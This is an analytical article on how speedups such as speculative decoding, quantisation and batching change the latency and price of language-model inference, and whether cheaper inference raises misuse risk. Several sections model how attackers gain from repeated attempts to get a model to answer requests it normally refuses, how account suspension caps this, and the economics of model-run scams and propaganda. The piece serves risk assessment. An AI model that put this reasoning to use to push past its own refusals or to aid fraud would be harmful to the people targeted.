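# Faster inference for language models and the risk of misuse: the arguments, the evidence, and what ethics statements say

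## What faster inference is and what it changes

Inference is running a trained language model to produce output. Every request takes processor time, memory and electricity, and for a widely used model, answering requests soon costs more than training did. Engineers therefore look for ways to produce text sooner or with fewer machines, and papers with new methods appear every week. The same methods can help people who use language models for fraud, disinformation or computer intrusion, and many of the papers end with a sentence or two on that possibility. Whether a faster model is also more dangerous depends largely on what "faster" means, because the word covers several changes that don't always occur together.

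### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One run of the model over the text so far (a "forward pass") gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A common tokenizer splits "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind" into 12 tokens, so the model has to run 12 times to write it (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024, *Looking back at speculative decoding*).

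Each run has to fetch all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For the largest models that can be about a terabyte per token, and fetching it is the slow part. A modern chip can do hundreds of arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but a transformer (the standard design for language models) needs only a few operations per byte when it generates text, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, point out that this limits the speed of ordinary generation. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the hardware can move 2,000 gigabytes a second, no single reply can come faster than 20 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

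Processing a prompt differs from generating a reply because all of the prompt's tokens exist at the start. The model can process them in parallel in one pass, reading its weights only once. A thousand-token prompt therefore takes one pass, though one with a lot of arithmetic, while a thousand-token reply takes a thousand passes.

Providers therefore charge more for writing tokens than for reading them. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a ratio of five, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same ratio. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 and $40, also a ratio of five. The ratio is eight for the older GPT-5 and four for o3, so it is partly a commercial choice. It is far below a thousand, presumably because a busy server writes replies for many users in each pass through the weights.

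### Speculative decoding

The best-known way to use the idle arithmetic capacity is speculative decoding. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google introduced it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). Chen and colleagues at DeepMind developed the same idea independently and published it a few months later.

Speculative decoding relies on some tokens being much easier to predict than others. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a text asks for the square root of 7 and then repeats the phrase before giving the answer. A small model will get the second "7" right because it is nearly a matter of copying, but the digits of the answer, 2.646, are harder. In speculative decoding, a small, fast "draft" model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model reads them in a single pass, just as it would read part of a prompt. That pass gives the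 large model's probabilities at every drafted position, which the software uses to test the drafted tokens. It keeps those before the first one that fails. Reading a handful of tokens takes the large model about as long as writing one, so each token that passes adds almost no time.

The large model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, and the shortcut must not change those probabilities. If the model always wrote its most probable token, the software could just check whether the drafted token matched. Instead, it accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the probability that the large model gives to x and q(x) is the draft model's. (Chen and colleagues swap the two letters.) If the software rejects x, it discards x and the rest of the draft, then draws a replacement for x from the positive part of p − q, scaled up so that the probabilities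 sum to one.

For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, the large model might assign them probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3) and the draft model q = (0.5, 0.5).

- Half the time the draft is A. The ratio 0.7/0.5 is above one, so the software always accepts. That gives A with probability 0.5.
- Half the time the draft is B. The software accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which gives B with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
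- In the remaining 0.2 of cases the software has rejected a B. Here p − q is (0.2, −0.2), its positive part is (0.2, 0), and scaling turns that into (1, 0). The replacement is always A.

The output is A with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, exactly the same as with the large model alone. The draft model's probabilities were far off, but this only made generation somewhat slower.

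The general proof works the same way. A token x is drafted and accepted with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is one minus the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, which equals the sum of max(0, p − q). The replacement distribution is max(0, p − q) divided by that same sum, so the sum cancels, and the probability of rejecting the draft and then choosing x is exactly max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two probabilities for x gives p(x).

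How much speed this buys depends on the acceptance rate a, the chance that a drafted token passes. In the two-token example it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Suppose the draft model writes g tokens at a time and each passes independently with probability a. Every pass of the large model yields at least one token, since a rejection produces a replacement. It yields a second if the first draft token passes, a third if the first two do, and so on up to a bonus token when the whole draft survives. The expected number of tokens per pass is

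1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and g = 4 that comes to 3.36.

The speedup is less than 3.36 times because drafting also takes time. Chen and colleagues ran the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that took 14.1 milliseconds per token on their hardware, while their draft model took 1.8 milliseconds. Drafting four tokens and checking them once would take about 21 milliseconds, and at 3.36 tokens per cycle that is a bit over twice as fast. The measured speedups were close to this, at 1.92 times on a news summarisation task and 2.46 times on a programming task, where the text is more predictable. The programming result exceeded the speed limit that memory sets on ordinary generation. Xia, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial Proposal*, put the usual speedup at two to four times.

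Speculative decoding gets this speed by doing more arithmetic. In the example, the large model evaluates five positions to get 3.36 tokens on average, which is about one and a half times the usual work per token, not counting the draft model's work. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* warns that the method doesn't help on hardware without spare computing capacity.

### Lossless and lossy speedups

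A lossless speedup leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged, while a lossy one changes the outputs somewhat in exchange for more speed. Speculative decoding with the test above is lossless. A lossy variant, called "lenience", loosens the test so that it accepts more of the draft.

Two runs can produce different text even when speculative decoding is lossless. Chen and colleagues claim losslessness only "within hardware numerics", because computers round numbers and a different order of operations rounds them differently. That can change one token, which can change the rest of the reply. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measure this effect on ordinary serving software. They set Llama 3.1 8B to write its most probable token every time, which in theory removes randomness. Even without speculative decoding, the serving system introduced variation, with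 replies to the same prompts averaging 737 tokens when it handled one request at a time and 674 when it handled 32 at once. Turning on speculative decoding changed the averages by about as much, in no consistent direction.

Because of the guarantee, a model that refuses a request nine times in ten at ordinary speed will refuse it just as often at triple speed, and the instructions it gives when it does agree will be no better. The speedup changes only how many attempts a user can make in an hour. Lossy methods have no such guarantee, so experimenters have to measure whether a safeguard still works under them.

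Two of the other families of speedup are lossless in their usual form. Caching stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step, and providers extend this to prompts that recur across requests (OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input to GPT-6 Astra). Multi-token prediction adds output layers that propose several tokens in one pass, and is lossless if the main model checks the proposals. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2.4-fold speedup from a related design with such a check.

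The other methods usually change the output. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often eight or four, so there is less to fetch. The rounding alters the model, though Chen and colleagues describe the loss in performance as small or nil. Sparse attention lets each new token draw on a selection of the earlier ones instead of all of them. Shorter reasoning reduces the working that many current models write before they answer. It is lossy almost by definition, but not always harmful. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that training models to think first improved the translations only marginally, while the gap in running cost widened with the number of output tokens.

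Diffusion language models do not fit the scheme well. They start from a row of blanks and fill it in over repeated passes across the whole text, many tokens at a time. A diffusion model is a separate model, not a faster version of an existing one, so it has no original output to preserve. Diffusion models can still be sped up in a lossy way. Sedykh, Sorokin and Malykh (2026), in *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal*, replaced a 12-layer model with a 4-layer one on a quarter of the passes and saved 16.7% of the arithmetic. Text quality, by their measure, fell by 3.4% when the smaller model ran passes at the start and the end, and by more when it ran passes in the middle.

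### Latency, throughput and price

Latency is the time one user waits for output. Throughput is the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all its users. Price is what a user pays per token. A method can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Batching, or generating many users' replies in the same pass, greatly raises throughput because each read of the model's weights serves the whole batch. But it doesn't make any single reply arrive sooner, and *DSDE* (2025) notes that users may have to wait for a place in a batch. Providers can also run small batches, which give quicker replies at a higher cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates this trade-off for popular models as a curve showing the fastest generation available at each cost per token.

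Speculative decoding helps most when a server handles few requests at once. With a single request, the server has spare computing capacity to use on draft tokens that may be rejected. With a hundred, the other requests already use that capacity, so work on rejected tokens delays them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a popular variant, EAGLE, sped up Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems by a factor of 1.73 at a batch size of 1, and by 1.21 at a batch size of 128.

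Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, turn this into a formula. They split the time a request takes into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of requests in progress. Let c1 be the ratio of the fixed part with speculative decoding to the fixed part without it, let c2 be the same ratio for the growing part, and let r be the load on the server as a fraction of what it could bear without speculative decoding. Then

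speedup = (1/c1) × (1 + (1 − c2) × r/(1 − r)).

In their measurements, c1 was always below one and c2 was usually above it. With invented but reasonable values of c1 = 0.5 and c2 = 1.2, the formula gives speculative decoding a speedup of 2 on an idle server, 1.6 at half load and 0.8 at three-quarters load. In the last case, users would wait less if the operator switched the method off.

This tendency has exceptions. Kong and colleagues found c2 below one when nearly every drafted token passed, and in that case the speedup grows with load. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports a larger gain at large batch sizes than at small ones for Llama 3.1 8B, the same model for which Liu and colleagues saw the gain shrink. It reports the expected decline only for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. The serving software and the length of the texts evidently matter. Newer variants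 also involve a smaller trade-off. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reaches almost five times the speed of ordinary generation while improving throughput, though again most at small batch sizes.

Of the three, price depends least directly on inference speed, because the provider sets it. Leviathan and colleagues note that faster generation on the same hardware means fewer machines are needed for the same traffic. That saving goes first to whoever owns the machines. Google uses speculative decoding in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but users pay nothing for a search with or without it. A provider that sells tokens can pass the saving on to customers, keep it as profit, or spend it on a larger model.

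Lower latency can even cost the customer more. Anthropic's *fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, and for Claude Fable 5.2 it costs double the standard rate. When the mode launched for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* put the markup at up to six times for the same gain in speed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $25 per million output tokens if the customer can wait, $50 at the standard speed and $100 in its own fast mode.

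These distinctions also apply to misuse. A scammer who holds live conversations with victims cares about latency, while someone who wants a million fake product reviews by next week cares about price and can use a slower, cheaper service. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) on their own machine gets the full saving from a new method as soon as they install it. A customer of a hosted model, which runs only on a provider's servers, gets whatever saving the provider passes on.

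### Misuse and marginal risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to harm others, for example through fraud, disinformation or computer intrusion. It does not include accidents or unintended bias. People can misuse slow models as well as fast ones, so the useful quantity is marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it.

The idea owes much of its currency in AI policy to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who were writing about the release of open-weight models. One of their examples is biological weapons. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming until one notices that the same information is on the internet. They ask anyone who assesses a misuse risk to go through six steps:

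1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the technology.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the technology adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. In their own trial assessments in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first assessment is old for this field, and much more capable models have been released since. But the difference between the two suggests that we shouldn't look for one answer that covers every kind of misuse.

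Kapoor and colleagues did not assess speedups, although they list forecasts of falling inference costs among the assumptions that would change an assessment. Their framework can be applied to speedups without much trouble. The natural baseline is the same model at its old speed and price. A more demanding baseline is what an attacker would have had a few months later anyway, from another speedup or a cheaper model, and the framework allows hypothetical baselines of this sort. A method can look significant against the first baseline and negligible against the second, and some disagreements about speedups probably arise because people use different baselines.

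Against either baseline, one could argue that faster inference raises the risk of misuse, because the same attacker can reach more victims or make more attempts, and people who previously could not afford the attack now can. One could also argue that it leaves the risk about the same, because the cost of running a model seldom held attackers back. A third argument is that it lowers the risk, because defenders also use models to filter messages, find flaws in software or monitor other models, and cheap inference helps them more than it helps attackers.

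## The case that faster inference raises misuse risk

The argument that faster inference leads to more misuse has four premises:

1. Speedups lower the price of generated text.
2. A lower price lets more people generate text, and lets each of them generate more.
3. The old price held back some harmful uses.
4. Safeguards do not improve at the same rate.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect a speedup to cause some extra misuse. The amount depends on how much the speedup lowers the price and how many harmful uses were previously too expensive.

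### How fast prices have fallen

Generating text has become cheaper, but estimates of how quickly differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group, used six tests of ability to measure how fast the price per token fell for models that matched a given score. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023 and got 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and got 53% on the same set. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a decline equivalent to about 64-fold a year.

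Prices per token can mislead, because many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a token costs a tenth as much but the answer takes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs the same. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier study did not account for this, and that developers who tune their models to popular tests may also have distorted its results. Its newer estimate is "very roughly" a 5- to 10-fold drop each year.

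Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reach the same range by pricing whole tests instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by its token price at the time, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted a trend to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, which tests competition mathematics. For a third test, on real software bugs, they had only 13 data points, and the margin of error is wide enough to include no fall at all.

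To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to these, so their prices should stay close to cost, and any faster fall among models in general probably reflects competition. They then divided out the yearly fall in hardware costs, about 30%, and attributed the rest to software. Their figures break down like this:

| Yearly fall in price due to | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
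|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three, multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 70% of the fall on the science questions and just under half on the mathematics. But the software estimate is shaky. Its 90% interval for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and the software gain disappears when Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model, not just the best-value ones. The best-value models are probably the right ones to use, since an attacker who compared models would pick them. "Software" includes the inference methods that this argument is about, but also better training data, more efficient model designs and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one).

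Falling prices don't help all attackers equally. Over the same period, the cost of getting the record score on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took a larger model or more reasoning. An attacker who always needs the best model therefore pays more each year. Attackers who need only text of modest quality also gain less, because it was already cheap. The price of the lowest band of scores on the science questions fell only 1.7-fold a year, compared with 31-fold for the highest band. Falling prices most help misuse that needs an ability somewhat behind the best, such as finding flaws in ordinary software.

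More recent figures show how much buyers can save by switching models, without any new inference method. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point lower, cost $1.04, and Kimi K3, three points lower, cost $0.94. Switching to either would have saved more than 60%. By September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, while other models with the same score cost $0.94 to $1.23. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

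Costs sometimes rise from one release to the next. Muse Spark cost $0.26 per task in July, $0.40 in August and $0.55 in September, even though Meta left token prices unchanged for the September release. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These prices fall much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability, presumably because the new models in each tier are also better.

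### What one speedup adds to the trend

Epoch AI lists speculative decoding as one of many causes of the decline in prices, along with sparse attention, compressed caches, distillation and shorter reasoning. The effect of a single method can be gauged by how long the trend would have taken to deliver the same saving. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, they halve about every three and a half to five months. A method that halves the cost of generation therefore brings the lower price that much sooner, if providers pass on the whole saving.

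Few new papers halve the cost compared with the methods already in use. A method that is 20% faster than the best existing one provides a gain equal to four to six weeks of the trend. Even this estimate is too high, because the trend already includes such papers and because the gains from two methods that use the same idle arithmetic capacity do not multiply.

This is a good objection to blaming one paper for much misuse, but a weaker defence of the whole field. Each author can truthfully say that their own method made prices fall a month sooner, yet the software gains continue every year.

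### More people, and more from each of them

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. They model the cost of training, which has dropped steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, performance depends on how much a developer spends, and the same amount buys better performance over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

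When efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large developer is the first to reach some dangerous ability, followed by the company and then the individual. By then, the large developer has moved well beyond it.

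The model applies to inference if spending more on running a language model gets better results. It clearly does on the science questions, where Gundlach and colleagues found that scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall, so roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and programming tests. Cheaper inference therefore strengthens well-funded attackers too, though how much depends on the task.

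The access effect is clearest with open-weight models. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* that a $2,000 consumer graphics card can run a model with 32 billion parameters at 200 tokens a second. That is 17 million tokens a day, for about $2 of electricity at the rate they assume. The model, EXAONE 4.0, scored higher on the science questions than Claude 4 Opus, which cost $75 per million output tokens. The best open models that fit on a consumer card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

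It is also plausible that people generate more text when it gets cheaper. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But Altman sells tokens and was describing customers in general, so this is weak evidence about criminals. Lower prices also give new people access only if the old price kept them out. It may not have kept anyone from producing a page of persuasive writing, since free chatbots have offered fluent text for years. Price could, however, keep people from attempting an attack that requires an agent to use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens.

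Pilz and colleagues also see some reason for optimism, because the best-funded developers encounter dangerous abilities first and so have time to warn others and prepare defences. For example, they can use a stronger model to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Even if everyone's models reach the same ceiling in a field, a large developer can run more copies, and run them faster.

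The length of this period matters, and cheaper inference shortens it. In an example from Epoch AI, prices fall 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. An attacker with $500 would be two years behind. At that rate, an additional method that halved the cost would shorten the delay by three to four months. Most of the delay may disappear if the leading developer publishes its model's weights or a thief takes them. Developers can also miss a dangerous ability in testing and learn about it from the people who misuse it. And Pilz and colleagues think that in some fields, usually illustrated by biology, a better model may not be enough to defend against a somewhat worse one.

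### Repeated attempts

Price can hold back a harmful use if most attempts at it fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose an attacker's chance of success on each attempt is 0.001. Success might mean that a model answers a request it normally refuses, or that a program it writes breaks into a certain system. With a budget for 100 attempts, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If a speedup cuts the cost of each attempt to a third, the same budget pays for 300 attempts, and the chance rises to 25.9%. This holds even for a lossless speedup, which leaves the chance of success per attempt unchanged but allows more attempts.

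The chance nearly triples here because success is still unlikely. An attacker who could already make 3,000 attempts had a 95% chance of success, so a speedup can add at most five percentage points. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, going from 100 attempts to 300 raises the overall chance from 0.01% to 0.03%, which will seldom change anyone's plans.

The calculation can also show which attacks are profitable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, a success costs c/p on average. With p = 0.001 and a cost of three cents an attempt, a success costs $30, which is more than a $20 prize is worth. At one cent an attempt, it costs $10, so the attack is profitable.

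Real attackers will usually do worse than the formula suggests, because attempts on the same target are not independent. For example, the average chance of 0.001 could come from one target in ten being vulnerable, with a 1% chance per attempt, and the other nine being immune. An attacker's chance of breaking into a randomly chosen target is then 6.3% after 100 attempts and 9.5% after 300. Tripling the attempts adds about three percentage points instead of sixteen, because most of the extra attempts go to immune targets.

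An attacker also has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. This is easy for a computer intrusion, where the program either gets in or doesn't, but much harder for someone who asks for a dangerous laboratory procedure 1,000 times and gets one correct answer. A checker that wrongly approves 1% of the bad answers would pass about ten of them along with the good one, and telling them apart may take the expertise that the person hoped to get from the model.

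In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) study what repeated attempts achieve across many problems of unequal difficulty. Their examples are mostly mathematics and programming, although they mention tests of a model's safeguards as another use. For many tasks, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts at each falls in proportion to k^(−α), where α is usually between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, tripling the attempts on each problem leaves 58% as many unsolved as before. Returns also diminish for someone who works on each problem until it is solved before moving to the next. With the same α, tripling the total number of attempts solves only about 1.7 times as many problems, because the hard ones use up so many attempts.

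Meir and colleagues prove that a simple change in the order of attempts avoids this. The user makes one attempt at each problem, discards those that are solved, and sends the rest to the back of the queue. As long as there are plenty of fresh problems, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The proof holds even if the checker makes some mistakes.

Faster inference should help criminals with many interchangeable targets, such as a million email addresses or unpatched servers, more than it helps someone who is after a particular bank. An attacker who will accept any target can try each one once and move on, while an attacker who wants a specific target has to get past its defenses.

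### Rare outputs at scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test a model on far fewer queries before release than users send it afterwards. If a harmful output occurs once in ten million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but at a billion queries a day it will occur about 100 times a day.

Their method uses the fact that some queries are far more likely than others to produce the unwanted output. They estimate this probability for each query in a test set and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the set gets larger. The growth is regular enough for them to forecast the highest probabilities among many more queries than they tested.

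The repeated-attempts formula assumes that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is fixed. But an attacker who rewords a request each time is searching for the wording with the highest p, and cheaper queries let them try more wordings. On the other hand, most of the extra traffic from a speedup comes from people who mean no harm. If one of them gets a harmful output by accident, that is a failure but not misuse. Developers can also use the forecasts before release to decide which weaknesses to fix.

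### Why scammers screen their victims

Conversation has been the most labor-intensive part of some crimes. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, examines one of them. The scam emails promise a fortune in return for an advance payment, and most people know the story well enough to delete them on sight. A more believable story would get more replies, so it seems odd that the scammers didn't use one.

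Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that takes a person's time. Most people who answered a believable email would become suspicious before they paid, and the scammer would have wasted the effort. An absurd email puts off sceptical people before they take up any of the scammer's time, so those who reply are the people most likely to pay.

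In the model, a scammer can reach N people, of whom a fraction d would eventually pay. The scammer gains G from each of these and loses C on each conversation with anybody else. If the scammer's screening lets through a fraction t of the people who would pay and a fraction f of those who would not, the profit is

N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C).

Looser screening raises both t and f. Talking to one more person is worthwhile for the scammer if that person's chance of paying is greater than C/(G + C). For example, if G is $2,000 and C is $20 worth of someone's time, it is worthwhile to talk only to people with at least about a 1% chance of paying.

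If a language model handles the conversation instead and writes 10,000 tokens at $50 per million, the conversation costs 50 cents, excluding the cost of reading the victim's messages. The scammer can then afford to talk to anyone with at least a one in 4,000 chance of falling for the scam. It no longer makes sense to put people off with an absurd story, and a believable one will draw in victims who would have deleted the old email.

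Most of this change comes from replacing a person with a model. A speedup that then cuts the cost from 50 cents to 17 lowers the threshold from one in 4,000 to one in 12,000. The people this adds are poor prospects because they fall between the two thresholds, and each is worth between 17 and 50 cents to the scammer on average. A million of them would still lose between $170,000 and $500,000 in total, so the speedup does add harm, but only over a very large number of conversations.

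The same limit applies to any attack that a price cut makes profitable, since its expected proceeds must lie between the new cost and the old one. But the harm to victims can be much greater than the attacker's gain, as when a criminal shuts down a hospital's computers for a small ransom. The scam calculation also includes only the cost of a conversation's tokens, though scammers must also collect the money without getting caught.

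### Whether safeguards keep up

The claim that safeguards lag behind faster inference rests more on reasoning than on measurement. If a model lets through one harmful request in a thousand, tripling the number of harmful requests triples the number that get through. Some defences also depend on people, such as AI company staff who review suspicious accounts or a bank's fraud team, and a faster model does not make them work faster. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use them.

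However, many safeguards are models too. A filter that checks every reply can benefit from the same speedups as the model that generates them, so a provider can keep checking all its traffic for about the same share of its costs. Other safeguards don't depend on speed. If a provider suspends an account after 50 refused requests, the attacker with p = 0.001 has at most a 4.9% chance of success per account, whether the budget would have paid for 100 attempts or 300. Opening more accounts takes time and money that faster inference does not save. Suspending accounts does not stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

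## The case that it changes little at the margin

Four separate arguments support the conclusion that text can get much cheaper without making much difference to the people who misuse it. Generation may be a small part of what a harmful operation costs. A lossless speedup doesn't let a model write anything it couldn't write before. If one method had stayed unpublished, attackers could have used another, or a cheaper model. And some harms depend on how many people notice the text, not on how much of it exists.

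### When generation is a small part of the cost

Suppose an operation costs C in total and spends a fraction s of that on running the model. This fraction is its generation share. The rest, (1 − s)C, goes on wages, advertising, fake accounts and so on. If the price of generation falls k-fold, the bill for generation drops from sC to sC/k, and the new total is

(1 − s)C + sC/k = C × (1 − s(1 − 1/k)).

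If generation makes up a share s of the total cost and its price falls by a factor of k, the total cost falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/k). When the price falls to a third, the total cost falls by 1.3% if generation's share is 2%, and by 53% if it is 80%.

The effect on the number of operations depends on demand. A simple assumption is that attackers spend a fixed budget, so the number of operations is inversely proportional to the cost of each one. The number then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s(1 − 1/k)), where s is inference's share of that cost and k is the factor by which inference becomes cheaper.

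| Generation share | Fall in total cost after a threefold price cut | Extra volume on the same budget | Extra volume if generation were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 14% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 53% | 114% | 400% |

The last column gives the upper limit on the combined effect of any number of price cuts, as long as the operation's other costs stay the same.

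Attackers might respond more strongly than this if lower costs attract new money. If volume grew with the inverse square of cost, the operation with an 80% share would grow 4.6-fold instead of 2.1-fold, but the one with a 2% share would still grow by less than 3%. Nobody has an estimate of how criminals' demand responds to price, so the closest evidence concerns ordinary customers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that a 1% price cut raises purchases of tokens by slightly more than 1% in the short run. They compare providers of the same model, so some of the increase comes from customers switching provider, and total demand should respond less. Over several years, it could respond more.

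In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the generation share for one kind of operation. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk with a political chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about five cents to run the model, so generation made up 1.4% of the total. Cutting the price of running the model to a third would have saved about three cents of the $3.68 spent per conversation.

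### Musser's model of a propaganda campaign

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, applies similar reasoning to covert campaigns that post messages under false identities. The model covers only the cost of producing short posts. It has five main variables:

- w is the hourly wage of a propagandist, between $1.41 and $9.53.
- L is the number of posts that a person can write in an hour, between 5 and 25.
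- α is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review its draft than write a post, between 2 and 10.
- p is the fraction of drafts that are good enough to use, perhaps after light editing.
- IC is the cost of generating one draft, between $0.0006 and $0.024.

The figures for wages and output come from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, one of which expected its staff to write 200 comments per shift. No one had measured how quickly propagandists review drafts, so Musser borrowed the range for α from studies of programmers who use AI. Musser based the generation costs on posts of about 40 tokens at 2023 prices, and set the top of the range ten times higher to allow for propagandists who run their own model.

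A person working alone produces posts at a cost of w/L each. With a language model, each draft costs w/(αL) to review and IC to generate. It takes 1/p drafts on average to get a usable one, so the model saves money if

(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L.

If generating a draft takes almost no time, this condition reduces to α > 1/p. Someone who reviews six times as fast as they write saves time if more than one draft in six is usable.

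Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges and found that a model starts to save money, on average, once 25% of its drafts are usable. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 51%. If 75% are usable, the cost per post falls by about 67%, saving about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model could save up to 70%. Most of the uncertainty comes from wages and working speeds. Varying the cost of generation across its whole 40-fold range hardly changed any of the results.

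These savings come from replacing writers with reviewers. A campaign that already uses a model saves far less from a further speedup. In the middle of Musser's ranges, writing a post by hand costs 36 cents, reviewing a draft costs 6.1 cents, and generating one costs about one cent. Generation is therefore 14% of the 7.1-cent cost of a draft. That share is the same whatever fraction of drafts is usable, because a rejected draft wastes review and generation in the same proportion. If a speedup cuts the price of generation to a third, the cost of a draft falls from 7.1 cents to 6.4 cents, or by 9%. For ten million posts with 75% of drafts usable, adopting the model saves $2.7 million, and the later speedup saves another $89,000.

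Even one cent is a high estimate for a hosted model. A 40-token post cost a quarter of a cent at GPT-4's 2023 price and costs a fifth of a cent at GPT-6 Astra's current output price, not counting the prompt or any reasoning. At those prices, generation's share of the cost is below 4%.

### When nobody reviews the drafts

Musser thought in 2023 that most propagandists would want a person to check each post, except in campaigns that only aim to distract. This assumption is now more out of date than the others, because current models can work as agents for hours without supervision. With less review, generation makes up a larger share of the cost of content. If a person checks only one draft in ten, review costs 0.6 cents per draft instead of 6.1, and generation makes up 62% of the total. Cutting the price of generation to a third then lowers the total by 41%. With no review, generation is the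 only cost, so the same cut lowers the total by two thirds.

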